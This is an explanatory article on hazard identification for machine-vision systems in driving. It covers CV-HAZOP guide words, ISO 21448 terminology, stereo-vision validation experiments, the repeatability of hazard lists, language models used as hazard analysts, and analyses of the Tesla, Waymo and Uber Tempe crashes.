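# Hazard identification for machine vision: listing the causes of failure and building benchmarks that cover them

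## Why vision systems need a hazard list, and the terms it uses

Machine vision is the use of software to extract information from camera images, such as where the pedestrians are, how far away the next car is, and which pixels show road. Most of this software is now learned perception, meaning that developers train it on example data instead of writing its rules by hand. Hazard identification for machine vision means systematically listing whatever can make such software give a wrong answer, so that developers can build a test set that includes every listed cause. The methods come from safety engineering, and the best-documented applications are in driving.

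The first concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), upgraded its investigation of the system to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and gives glare and airborne obscurants as examples of conditions in which the cameras perform much worse. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of those the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not yet found a defect.

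In the other case, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, and according to WPTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*, the pickup took up parts of two lanes. Waymo (2024) traced the collisions to the mismatch in orientation between the two trucks, which led its software to predict the wrong motion for the pickup. This explanation concerns how the software interpreted the pickup, not how well the sensors could see it. No one was injured, and Waymo began deploying a fix on 20 December 2023. The case is an imperfect example of a vision failure, because predicting an object's motion comes after perceiving it. A purely visual equivalent would be a network that has learned to recognise pedestrians from upright figures and misses a man lying on the road in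 a sharp daylight picture.

A **hazard** is any condition or weakness that can lower the quality of a perception system's output, not the accident that may follow. Glare is a **visual hazard**, which lies in the scene, the light or the sensor. The failure on the towed truck points to an **algorithmic weakness**, a property of the algorithm or trained model that makes it fail on input that contains enough information for it to succeed.

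One crash can belong under both headings. Tesla's software includes a function meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The glare is a visual hazard, and the failure to detect a washed-out image is a weakness of the software. According to Tesla's own analysis, an updated version of the function might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

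The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. A second type of sensor may help against glare, but it won't help a network that has never learned what a towed truck looks like. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for whole automated vehicles. Developers cannot foresee every situation in an open world, which is a problem for any automated vehicle, however they build it. Opaque models, and outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly, are problems of AI in particular. Nolte and colleagues also warn against separating the two kinds of problem too strictly, since gaps in what developers know about the world reappear as gaps in the training data.

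### Why nobody can test every image

There are too many possible images to test a vision system on every one, although doing so would find every fault. An 8-bit greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, small by present standards, has 307,200 pixels, each of which can take 256 values, so there are 256 to the power 307,200 possible images. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a public hazard checklist for computer vision, puts the number at about 10^739,811. A machine that had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27. Most of the possible images are noise that no camera would deliver, but far too many remain without them, and colour and video multiply the number again.

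Software testers normally avoid this problem by using equivalence classes. They divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and test one or two members of each. A few ages are enough to test a program that checks whether a customer is an adult. Nobody has found a way to define these groups for images, because no formula picks out all the pictures that show a tree, or all those that show something other than a car.

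A hazard list avoids this problem by describing the groups in words. An entry such as "low sun directly ahead of the camera" stands for very many images that are difficult for the same reason, and the test set needs only some of them. Zendel and colleagues conclude that a test set is complete when it includes every relevant hazard on the list, and that an image can be removed if it only repeats hazards already present. Both conclusions assume that a system performs similarly on images that share a hazard. This is a big assumption, because a system may cope with weak glare and fail in strong glare. The list also omits any hazard its writers did not know about.

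### What an average score hides

Testers score a vision system by comparing its output with the **ground truth**, the reference answer for each image. People may draw the ground truth by hand, or it may come from a more accurate instrument, such as a laser scanner.

Suppose that 1,000 test images each show one pedestrian, and that the camera faces a low sun in ten of them. Two hypothetical detectors find the following numbers of pedestrians.

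| | Ordinary light (990 images) | Low sun (10 images) | All 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 980 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Detector B | 965 | 9 | 97.4% |

Detector A has the better overall score, but it detects nothing when the sun is low, a condition that a commuter driving east could meet every morning. Testers find this fault only if they score the low-sun images separately. A group of inputs that share a property and are scored separately is called a **slice**. Ten images are too few to tell whether B's true rate in low sun is 90% or 70%, but they are enough to show that A has a serious problem.

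Many vision tasks need a finer measure than found or not found. In segmentation the system assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. The usual score is **intersection over union** (IoU). For one class, let P be the set of pixels that the system marks and G the set that the ground truth marks:

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

If the true pedestrian region has 1,000 pixels and the system marks 900, of which 800 are correct, the union has 1,100 pixels and the IoU is 800/1,100, or about 0.73. **Mean IoU** is the average IoU over all classes. It protects small classes to some extent, because pedestrians count as much as road although they fill far fewer pixels. But the mean can look good even when the system fails completely on one class. If nine classes score 0.85 and a tenth, pedestrians, scores zero, the mean is 0.765. Averaging over classes also does not reveal failures in rare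 conditions, because a few foggy images have little effect on each class's IoU when most images are clear.

Averages also mix small errors with dangerous ones. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving planners under sensor noise, sorts failures into six bands of severity. Two disturbances can produce the same mean error in the planned path but carry different risks if one causes mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones. The study also found that an average can overstate risk, since a single noise limit for all traffic situations was stricter than necessary in four of the six it examined. These results concern planning, but averages can mislead in the same ways when used to measure perception.

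### Benchmarks for ranking and test sets for finding faults

A public benchmark serves mainly to rank systems by running them all on the same fixed images. Validation establishes whether one system does its job reliably under difficult conditions, so a validation set consists of cases chosen because they are hard. (Verification, which people often confuse with validation, checks whether the programmers implemented the specification correctly.) Zendel and colleagues conclude that ranking benchmarks are unsuitable for validation. They also complain that hardly anyone tests the benchmarks that researchers use to test every new algorithm.

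There is evidence to support this suspicion of the datasets. Zendel and colleagues cite work by Torralba and Efros, who successfully trained classifiers to recognise which dataset a picture came from. Each dataset evidently has its own regularities, and an algorithm can do well by fitting them. Zendel and colleagues also cite Ponce and colleagues, who found typical poses and too little clutter in the image collections they examined.

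The opposite mistake is to read a validation score as a forecast. If a third of the images in a set show fog, glare or heavy rain, the score gives the failure rate for that set, but the rate on the road depends on how often those conditions occur there. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, separate the risk in a single scene from the average risk that a product brings to society. For emergency braking, they follow an example that uses as its reference the average distance people drive between rear-end collisions, which is the distance all vehicles cover in a year divided by the number of such collisions. No collection of difficult images can show that a system meets such a target. The paper also reviews the known ways of reducing test driving and finds none that could fully replace it.

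### The vocabulary of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers driving risks that arise even when nothing is broken. For example, a camera and a network can both work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian. The standard applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and processing algorithms to understand the surroundings, from simple driver assistance to full automation. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO marks the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision.

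Two ISO terms recur throughout this field. A **functional insufficiency** is a shortcoming either in the specification (nobody wrote down that the car must recognise towed vehicles) or in performance (the specification includes them, but the software fails to recognise them correctly). A **triggering condition** is a specific condition of a driving scenario that turns the shortcoming into a wrong output. In ISO's account, a triggering condition that activates an insufficiency in one component, such as the perception software, produces an "output insufficiency". One or more output insufficiencies can then contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Harm follows only if the scenario also contains something the vehicle can hit and nobody regains control in time.

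The terms in ISO 21448 do not match visual hazards and algorithmic weaknesses one for one. Low sun and a pickup being towed backwards are both triggering conditions, but only the sun degrades the image. A noisy camera sensor is a visual hazard, but under ISO 21448 it would normally count as an insufficiency of the system. The standard also defines "hazard" differently, as a potential source of harm that arises from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. A vision tester would call an unlit pedestrian a hazard, but under the standard's definition the hazard arises when the car fails to brake.

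ISO illustrates the chain with a motorway assistant that has one flaw in its sensing and another in the camera that monitors the driver. An accident happens only if the triggering conditions for both flaws occur while the driver is inattentive. A flaw can therefore remain in a fleet for a long time without causing an accident, so an accident-free record is poor evidence that the flaw is absent.

Older safety ratings can miss such weaknesses too. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the feature switches on where the driver still needs to steer, even though every component works as designed. Their ISO 26262 analysis put this in the lowest category,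 which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. Their ISO 21448 analysis identified a hazard that could cause severe injury, and they traced one possible cause to a flaw in what the model had learned. The study is a paper exercise by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm.

Once developers know a triggering condition, they can easily turn it into a test. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the procedure. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, identify the triggering conditions, combine each with a driving situation to form a scenario, and set pass and fail criteria for the vehicle's response. They still need a way to find the triggering conditions and the weaknesses.

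### Three ways to search for causes

**Fault tree analysis** starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. The analyst writes down an unwanted event, such as "own car hits the car in front", and then the conditions that would lead to it, in this case that the speed is too high and the braking is insufficient. The analyst explains each condition in the same way, joining causes with "and" or "or", until only elementary causes remain. The method handles combinations of causes well, but the analyst must already know which unwanted event to start from and understand the system well enough to trace it back.

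In **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA), a team works forward from the components of a system. It lists the ways each component can fail, then works out the effect on the system, the probability, and what would reduce the risk. This suits a pump or a relay, whose failures engineers have recorded for decades, but a newly trained network has no such record.

**Hazard and operability analysis** (HAZOP), which came from the chemical industry, starts from what each part of the system should do. A team of experts describes each part by a few parameters, then combines every parameter with **guide words** such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse" to find possible deviations. In a chemical plant, they combine "reverse" with "flow" and ask what happens if liquid runs backwards through a pipe. In a vision system, they combine "no" with "reflected light" and consider a surface so dark that the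 camera receives no light from it. The team works out the consequences of each deviation and can also ask what might cause it.

Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP for computer vision because it works on systems that people know little about at the outset, and because its guide words prompt ideas that analysts using the other methods must come up with unaided. An analyst can start from a description of the parts and their intended behaviour, without an accident to explain or a catalogue of known failures. HAZOP is laborious, since every additional guide word must be applied to every parameter. It also considers one deviation at a time, so analysts are more likely to overlook a failure that needs both rain and oncoming headlights than they would be with a fault tree. They can combine the methods by using HAZOP to produce the list and a fault tree to examine its most serious entries.

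### The order of the work

1. The team defines the vision task and the conditions of use, applies guide words to the scene, the light and the sensor, and rewords the resulting hazards for the task.
2. It analyses the algorithm for weaknesses that follow from its design and its training.
3. It probes the trained model for weaknesses that neither analysis predicted.
4. It turns the combined list into a test plan that states which hazards to test, how severe to make them and how many images each needs.
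5. It photographs, selects or generates the images and prepares the ground truth.
6. It runs the system and scores each hazard as a slice of its own.
7. It checks which listed hazards the test set still lacks, and adds to the list when use in the field turns up new ones.

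## Listing hazards with guide words

A team needs a description of a system before it can apply guide words to it. For chemical plants, where the chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1970s, the drawings of pipes and vessels provide that description. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) argues that engineers cannot apply the method to automated vehicles unchanged, because the standard has no guide words for the tasks of such a vehicle. Computer vision also lacks guide words for its tasks, and it has no equivalent of plant drawings. Zendel and colleagues therefore drew up a model of vision first and then added their own guide words.

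### A model that follows the light

The model describes how information travels from its source to the program's answer. Light leaves a lamp or the sun, passes through a medium such as air or fog, and falls on objects, which reflect some of it onto other objects or into the camera. The camera turns the light into digital data, from which the algorithm extracts an answer. Each transition can distort or destroy information, and Zendel and colleagues treat anything that causes such a loss as a hazard. They borrowed information theory's idea of a noisy path from sender to receiver and the rendering equation from computer graphics. The equation describes how the light in a scene reaches a virtual camera, and so shows what can influence a picture.

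They then divided the model into seven parts, which they call locations:

1. light sources
2. the medium
3. the single object
4. objects in combination, for hazards such as one object hiding or mirroring another
5. the optics and mechanics of the camera
6. the electronics of the camera
7. the algorithm

Analysts list each hazard under the location where information is first lost, so that the same hazard doesn't appear under several headings. A flickering street lamp, for example, belongs under light sources, even though its effects only show up later, as damage to the image and then a missed pedestrian in the output. The list leaves out interactions that help the system, such as a depth camera projecting a pattern onto a blank wall to give it texture. It does include failures of these aids, such as interference between the patterns of two projectors.

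### Parameters and guide words

Each location has a set of parameters that describe its state. The medium has five:

- **Transparency:** how much the medium dims light of each wavelength over a given distance.
- **Spectrum:** which colours it absorbs.
- **Texture:** variations in density, and surface shapes such as waves on water.
- **Wave properties:** polarisation and coherence.
- **Particles:** the effects of the particles that make up the medium.

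The analysts combined every parameter with 17 guide words. Every HAZOP uses the first seven, and Zendel and colleagues added or adapted the other ten to cover space and time.

| Group | Guide word | Example in vision |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | An object has no texture |
| Basic | More | A lamp shines more brightly than expected |
| Basic | Less | The exposure is too short |
| Basic | As well as | A surface is shiny as well as dull |
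| Basic | Part of | Another object hides part of the target |
| Basic | Reverse | A light source casts a shadow |
| Basic | Other than | A lamp projects a different pattern of light |
| Space | Where else | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
| Space | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern |
| Space | Spatial aperiodic | The texture of an object is random |
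| Space | Close / remote | A reflecting object is closer than expected |
| Space | In front of / behind | One object hides another completely |
| Time | Early / late | The iris of the camera opens too early |
| Time | Before / after | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
| Time | Faster / slower | An object moves faster than expected |
| Time | Temporal periodic | A lamp flickers 50 times a second |
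| Time | Temporal aperiodic | A lamp fails at random moments |

The seven locations have 52 parameters in total, and pairing each with the 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Some make no sense, such as applying "close" or "remote" to the camera's electronics. But Zendel and colleagues found that even the awkward combinations led analysts to hazards they would otherwise have had trouble finding.

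### From a combination to an entry

For each combination, an analyst writes down what the deviation could mean, its consequence, and an example of its effect on a vision system. Entry 271 combines the medium, its parameter "particles" and the guide word "faster". The meaning is that particles move faster than expected, as snow does in a strong wind. The consequence is motion blur, because a fast particle travels some distance while the shutter is open. In the example, the blurred particles obscure the scene and recognition gets much worse. A test set would need pictures with fast particles in the air to cover this entry.

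A second entry, number 1059, comes from an odd-sounding combination. For the optics, the analyst applies the guide word "where else" to the parameter "aperture" (the opening that lets light through the lens). Reflections between the lens elements can project the aperture's outline into the picture as a ghost image, which the algorithm may mistake for an object. Every entry has a permanent number, so that two laboratories can be sure they mean the same hazard.

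*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes HAZOP as normally a group exercise. For CV-HAZOP, several analysts went through the same combinations separately, then compared and discussed their results. At least three of the four authors covered every location, and specialists from Siemens, Heidelberg and the Fraunhofer institute IPA also contributed. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts worked on it in total, over a year. Working separately takes more effort, but it keeps the first person to speak from influencing the others.

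The group kept a combination if even one analyst had found a sensible meaning for it. This rule makes the list more complete, but it also lets in many entries that don't matter for a given task. When experts later reviewed the list for stereo vision, they judged only 289 of its 947 entries relevant. There are more entries than the 884 combinations because one combination can have several meanings, and one meaning several consequences.

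The published list has since grown to 1,470 entries, according to Zendel's doctoral dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), though some of the increase may come from a different way of counting. A 2017 paper reprinted in the dissertation still gives 947 meaningful entries but quotes an entry numbered 1350, so the numbering evidently included many entries that the experts did not consider meaningful.

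### Testing the list on stereo vision

A list of hazards is useful only if the hazards do make vision harder. Zendel and colleagues tested this on stereo vision, which measures distance with two cameras side by side. For each pixel in one picture, the algorithm looks for the pixel in the other that shows the same point of the scene. The shift between the two positions, called the disparity, is larger for nearer points. A white wall is difficult to match because its patches all look alike.

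They used three public datasets: two Middlebury collections of indoor scenes, from 2006 and 2014, and KITTI, a set of road scenes. The evaluators divided the relevant entries among themselves, searched each dataset for their share, and outlined at least one instance of every hazard they found. In total, they outlined 236 regions in 98 of the 243 image pairs.

The next step was to compare the errors inside these regions with the errors elsewhere, using four kinds of mask to select the pixels that counted:

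- **Shape:** the region exactly as the evaluator outlined it.
- **Box:** a rectangle of the same size, centred on the same point.
- **Random:** a rectangle of the same size at a random position in the same image, with 100 random positions for every region.
- **Whole image:** everything except a strip at the left edge.

The random rectangular masks are the control. If hazard regions had high error rates only because they were small or came from unusual images, the random masks would have high error rates too.

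The error rate for each mask is the number of wrong pixels divided by the number of pixels with ground truth. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by two pixels or more, or if the algorithm gives no disparity for it. The table shows the error rate under the shape masks divided by the error rate for whole images. A value of 1.50 means errors were 50% more frequent in the hazard regions. Of the six algorithms, the first three match small blocks of pixels or smooth such matches across the image, and the other three are more elaborate methods from around 2011 to 2014.

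| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.86 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| SCAA | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.07 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, and the median is about 1.6. The KITTI figures are the least reliable, because the laser scanner used for ground truth measured less than half of the pixels, and only 37% of those in the hazard regions. Reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials disturb the laser as well as the stereo algorithm, so some of the hardest pixels were probably not scored.

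To find out whether chance could explain the differences, the group used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes no assumption that the errors follow a bell curve. For every image pair, the tester subtracts the error rate under one mask from the error rate under the other. The tester then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, puts the signs back, and adds up the ranks. With differences of +5, −1 and +3 percentage points, the ranks are 3, 1 and 2, and the sum W is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. If neither mask is harder, positive and negative ranks tend to cancel out and W stays near zero. For N non-zero differences, the test value is

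z = W / √(N(N+1)(2N+1)/6)

When N is greater than 9, z roughly follows a normal distribution, and an absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The overall values below combine the results of all six algorithms.

| Comparison | Overall z (absolute) | Harder | Algorithms with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and whole image | 9.64 | Shape | 5 of 6 |
| Box and whole image | 9.43 | Box | 5 of 6 |
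| Shape and random | 8.53 | Shape | 5 of 6 |
| Box and random | 8.23 | Box | 5 of 6 |
| Shape and box | 4.89 | Shape | 3 of 6 |
| Random and whole image | 1.10 | No significant difference | 0 of 6 |

Random patches were about as hard as whole images, so the result depends on where the patch lies, not on its size. Rectangles worked almost as well as exact outlines and take much less time to draw.

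The exception was SCAA, which reached only 0.87 in the comparison of shape masks with whole images. Its error rate almost doubled in the hazard regions of Middlebury 2014, but over all three datasets the effect was too irregular to rule out chance.

The overall value of 9.64 overstates the evidence because it treats six results on the same image pair as separate pieces of evidence, although when one algorithm fails on an image, the others often will too. The values for single algorithms, from 0.87 to 5.95, are a fairer guide. The scoring may also have exaggerated the effect for SAD, Census and SGBM. The group ran these three with a filter that discards matches where there is too little texture, and the scoring counted discarded matches as errors.

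A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no comparison group. The regions experts marked with the list in hand were harder than other regions, but experts without a list might have marked the same ones, so the experiment can't show that the guide words helped. Most of the hazards the evaluators found involved overexposure, underexposure, low texture and occlusion, which stereo specialists would look for anyway. The more unusual entries, such as those on several light sources or on the medium, mostly had no examples in the three datasets, so the experiment barely tested them. A direct test would have two groups of experts analyse the same system, one with guide words and one without, and count how many of the hazards each group found later caused errors.

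None of the six algorithms was a trained neural network, which limits how far the result applies to the systems now in use. The dissertation reprints a follow-up study that partly fills this gap. In it, the group tested a wider range of algorithms, including MC-CNN, which uses a neural network trained to compare image patches. This time the analysts assigned hazards to whole images. For every algorithm and dataset, a larger share of the hazard images than of the other images fell in the bands where at least 20% of pixels were badly wrong. But the analysts' instructions favoured images that showed a hazard strongly and over a large area, so they had partly selected for difficulty. MC-CNN also learns only one step of stereo matching, which makes it very different from a network that recognises pedestrians.

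### Would another team write the same list?

Zendel and colleagues hope that testers who now plan to drive a million kilometres can instead choose the right 100 kilometres. This only works if the list of hazards contains nearly all the relevant ones and doesn't depend too much on who wrote it.

Safety engineers call the second property repeatability. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which concerns a different method of hazard analysis, describes a way to test it, which is to have several analysts independently apply the same method to the same system and then compare their results. It also points out that analysts with different perspectives model the same system differently, and that these differences affect every later step of the analysis.

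Chemical companies often run the same process at several sites, and each site does its own HAZOP, which provides some evidence of how far teams agree. In *PHAs at Identical Plants*, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) compared the analyses for two processes, each in use at several sites. Hazards that only one site had recognised were as common as hazards that all of them had recognised. Schmidt and Herbig reject the common belief that different teams looking at the same process will get the same results. They think a HAZOP is valuable for the discipline it imposes on a team and the record it leaves of the team's judgement. Vision teams should expect at least as much disagreement, since a chemical process is much better understood than a street scene.

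Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, based their experiment on a British defence contract for which two suppliers were competing, so two organisations were working on the same requirement at the same time. A car maker that asks two suppliers for a perception system could compare their hazard lists in the same way.

CV-HAZOP would have been well suited to a repeatability test, because several people analysed every location separately, but the published papers describe the merged list and don't report how far the separate lists overlapped. A team that repeats the exercise should keep the separate lists, because their overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone has missed. Suppose one analyst finds 60 hazards and a second finds 50, with 30 in common. The second analyst has found half of the first one's hazards, so the second list probably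 contains about half of all the hazards. That suggests a total of 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, so about 20 are missing from the merged list of 80.

The calculation assumes that the analysts work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find, and neither assumption is quite true. If both analysts trained in the same laboratory, their lists might share 45 hazards. The estimated total is then about 67 and the merged list has 65 entries, so the list looks almost complete even though both analysts miss the same hazards. High agreement suggests a complete list only if the analysts have different backgrounds.

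It is unclear, in machine vision and in other fields, how many analysts a team needs and what kind. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), which applies hazard analysis to unfair treatment in organisations, calls for studies of how the number and mix of analysts affect what they find. It recommends that people with direct knowledge of the process take part throughout, rather than only review the finished list. For a driving system, that would mean including test drivers and the engineers who maintain the cameras alongside the vision researchers.

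### Common faults in hazard lists

If a parameter is missing, no guide word can make up for it. If the description of the medium had not included particles, nobody would have combined "faster" with them, and entry 271 would not exist. But each new parameter adds 17 combinations to check, and each new guide word adds 52. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns that the results become doubtful when there are too many or too few guide words, or when the team hasn't clearly defined the boundary of the system under study. A team studying a vision system has to decide early whether the system includes the windscreen, the headlights and the software that warns of a dirty lens.

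Vague entries are harder to notice, because they look like finished work. Entry 370 combines the complexity of an object with the guide word "more". It means that the object is more complex than expected, and the example given is that the algorithm doesn't recognise it correctly. No one could take a photograph from that description, and almost any recognition failure would fit it. The follow-up study acknowledged that different analysts could read the same generic entry in considerably different ways. In its list for stereo vision, the group reworded the neighbouring entry, which covers objects that are less complex than expected. That entry now describes a simple object without texture or shading, such as a plain grey sphere. Analysts can test an entry by asking someone who wasn't at the meetings to find a picture of it.

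A team can also miss hazards because it is tired. Feltoe (2013), writing about why HAZOPs fail in industry, wants a leader with enough stamina to give the last guide word the same care as the first. In a list of 884 combinations, a tired team could easily neglect the time-related guide words if they always come last. If analysts work separately, each can start at a different point in the list so that the same combinations don't always come last. Feltoe also wants the leader to be independent of the project and an expert in the HAZOP process, while the team supplies the knowledge of the design. A leader who designed the perception system has reasons, conscious or not, to pass quickly over its weak points.

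### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can quickly propose a meaning for all 884 combinations, and researchers have started to test them on hazard analysis. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues on whether language models can carry out a HAZOP without human intervention, and a 2026 benchmark by Dokas for hazard analysis in safety-critical systems. Two experiments on related tasks suggest where a vision team should be careful.

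In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five models 60 scenarios with readings from physical sensors. When a single reading was over its limit, the models recognised the danger almost every time (scores of 0.975 to 1). In other scenarios, several readings were high at once but each was below its own limit. None of the models gave a precautionary warning in these cases, and they scored 0 to 0.208 on one related measure and 0 to 0.592 on another. The five included GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, and newer models may do better.

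If the weakness carries over to vision, a language model would be least useful for the combinations that HAZOP already handles poorly, such as light rain with slightly worn headlights. Running several models might not add variety, because all five failed in the same way.

In the second experiment, on judgements of severity, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models, among them ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with human experts on 18 cybersecurity scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models rated the risk 1.66 points lower on average than the experts did. Nobody knows the true risk in these scenarios, so the experts may have overestimated it. Still, a team that lets a model delete entries it judges harmless could lose hazards that the team's own experts would have kept.

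Using a model to add entries is safer than using it to remove them. Under CV-HAZOP's merging rule, an additional contributor can only make the list longer, and a bad suggestion takes a few minutes to review. The human analysts should finish their own lists before they see the model's suggestions, for the same reason that they work separately.

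## Analysing the algorithm for its own weaknesses

Most of the CV-HAZOP list concerns what happens to an image before any software processes it. The last of its seven locations, the algorithm, covers failures that occur even when the image is good enough. Analysts can look for these failures before running any tests, by reasoning from the design. ISO 21448 suggests analysing the system's architecture in this way, but *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2024) points out that the standard offers no concrete method. Researchers have since proposed several methods, which differ mainly in what they break down into parts.

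### One location for the whole algorithm

Entry 1350 of CV-HAZOP combines the algorithm's parameter "models" with the guide word "part of". This combination means that the models are incomplete, and the entry's example is the resulting misdetections. A model could be a template of a pedestrian's outline or an assumption about how cars move. If a programmer wrote the template by hand, the entry is a usable prompt, because someone can read the template and look for what is missing.

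A trained network has no template for an analyst to inspect. If it misses people in wheelchairs, the training set may contain too few of them, the labels may leave them out, or the network may shrink the image so much that those far away disappear. Each cause needs a different test and remedy, and entry 1350 doesn't help an analyst tell the causes apart.

The parameters are generic because they must suit every vision program, from a barcode reader to a driverless car. Zendel's examples of how an algorithm loses information are rounding errors and integration, which come from software that calculates with formulas. A modern detector also has a training set, a loss function (the error measure that training minimises), several processing stages and often a memory of earlier frames. All of these can cause failures, and a team that wants to apply guide words to them has to add them as parameters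 itself.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much can depend on one such part. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the road was dry and lit by street lamps. The system reported no sensor fault and first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

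According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then gave most objects a goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. It used the goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict a path.

Two of the software's rules turned out to matter. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. It also assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

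| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
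| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the lanes, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time it relabelled her, it discarded the evidence of her sideways movement. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software used the goal it assigned to that class and predicted that she would travel along the lane. According to the NTSB, the system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within its braking limits.

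By a rough calculation, a correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have given the software enough time to stop the car. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking at up to 5 m/s³. Stopping from 45 mph within these limits takes about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. The calculation leaves out a one-second delay that Uber had built in against false alarms.

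The correct label might not have been enough. The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. If the label had alternated between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", the software would have lost the object's history at each change.

The labels in the record came from radar and lidar (a laser scanner), so this was not a failure of camera vision, but a camera-only system with the same tracking rule would have the same weakness. The safety driver's distraction also contributed to the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

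The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks from limitations it had anticipated, including the system's inability to classify and predict a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software to consider tracking history. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber claimed the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

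Entry 1350 does describe this crash, since a model that gives pedestrians a goal only near crosswalks is incomplete. But it is so general that it would hardly have led anyone to the rule about tracking history. If a team makes the object's class and its tracking history separate parameters, the ordinary guide words are enough:

| Parameter | Guide word | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking history | No | What path does the software predict for a moving object without a history? |
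| Tracking history | Less | How long after a reset does the predicted direction stay wrong? |
| Object class | Temporal aperiodic | What happens if the class keeps changing while the object moves steadily? |
| Object class | As well as | Which class does a person pushing a bicycle get? |
| Goal | No | Does the software treat an object without a goal as harmless? |

It is hard to know in advance that tracking history belongs among the parameters, though the right guide words are easy to pick after a crash. A team that studied only the classifier might note that it could mistake a pedestrian for a vehicle, but assume that a later frame would correct the mistake. In Tempe, that correction would have reset the tracking history again.

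### Dividing a learning system into levels

Yi Qi and colleagues designed a version of HAZOP specifically for systems with learned components, which they call HILLS. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, they apply it to an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. They divide the robot into eleven parts, or nodes, on three levels:

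- **System:** the user, the hardware and the transmission of data.
- **Machine-learning lifecycle:** data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings, deployment and localisation.
- **Inside the network:** extracting features from the image and detecting objects.

For each node, the analysts write down a deviation, the hazard it leads to, the cause and a remedy. In one row for labelling, the deviation is a wrong label, the hazard is low prediction accuracy, the cause is a human mistake and the remedy is to check the labels. A wrong label can't damage a robot directly, so Qi and colleagues call the result a latent hazard. It becomes dangerous if the detector misclassifies an obstacle and the robot steers into it.

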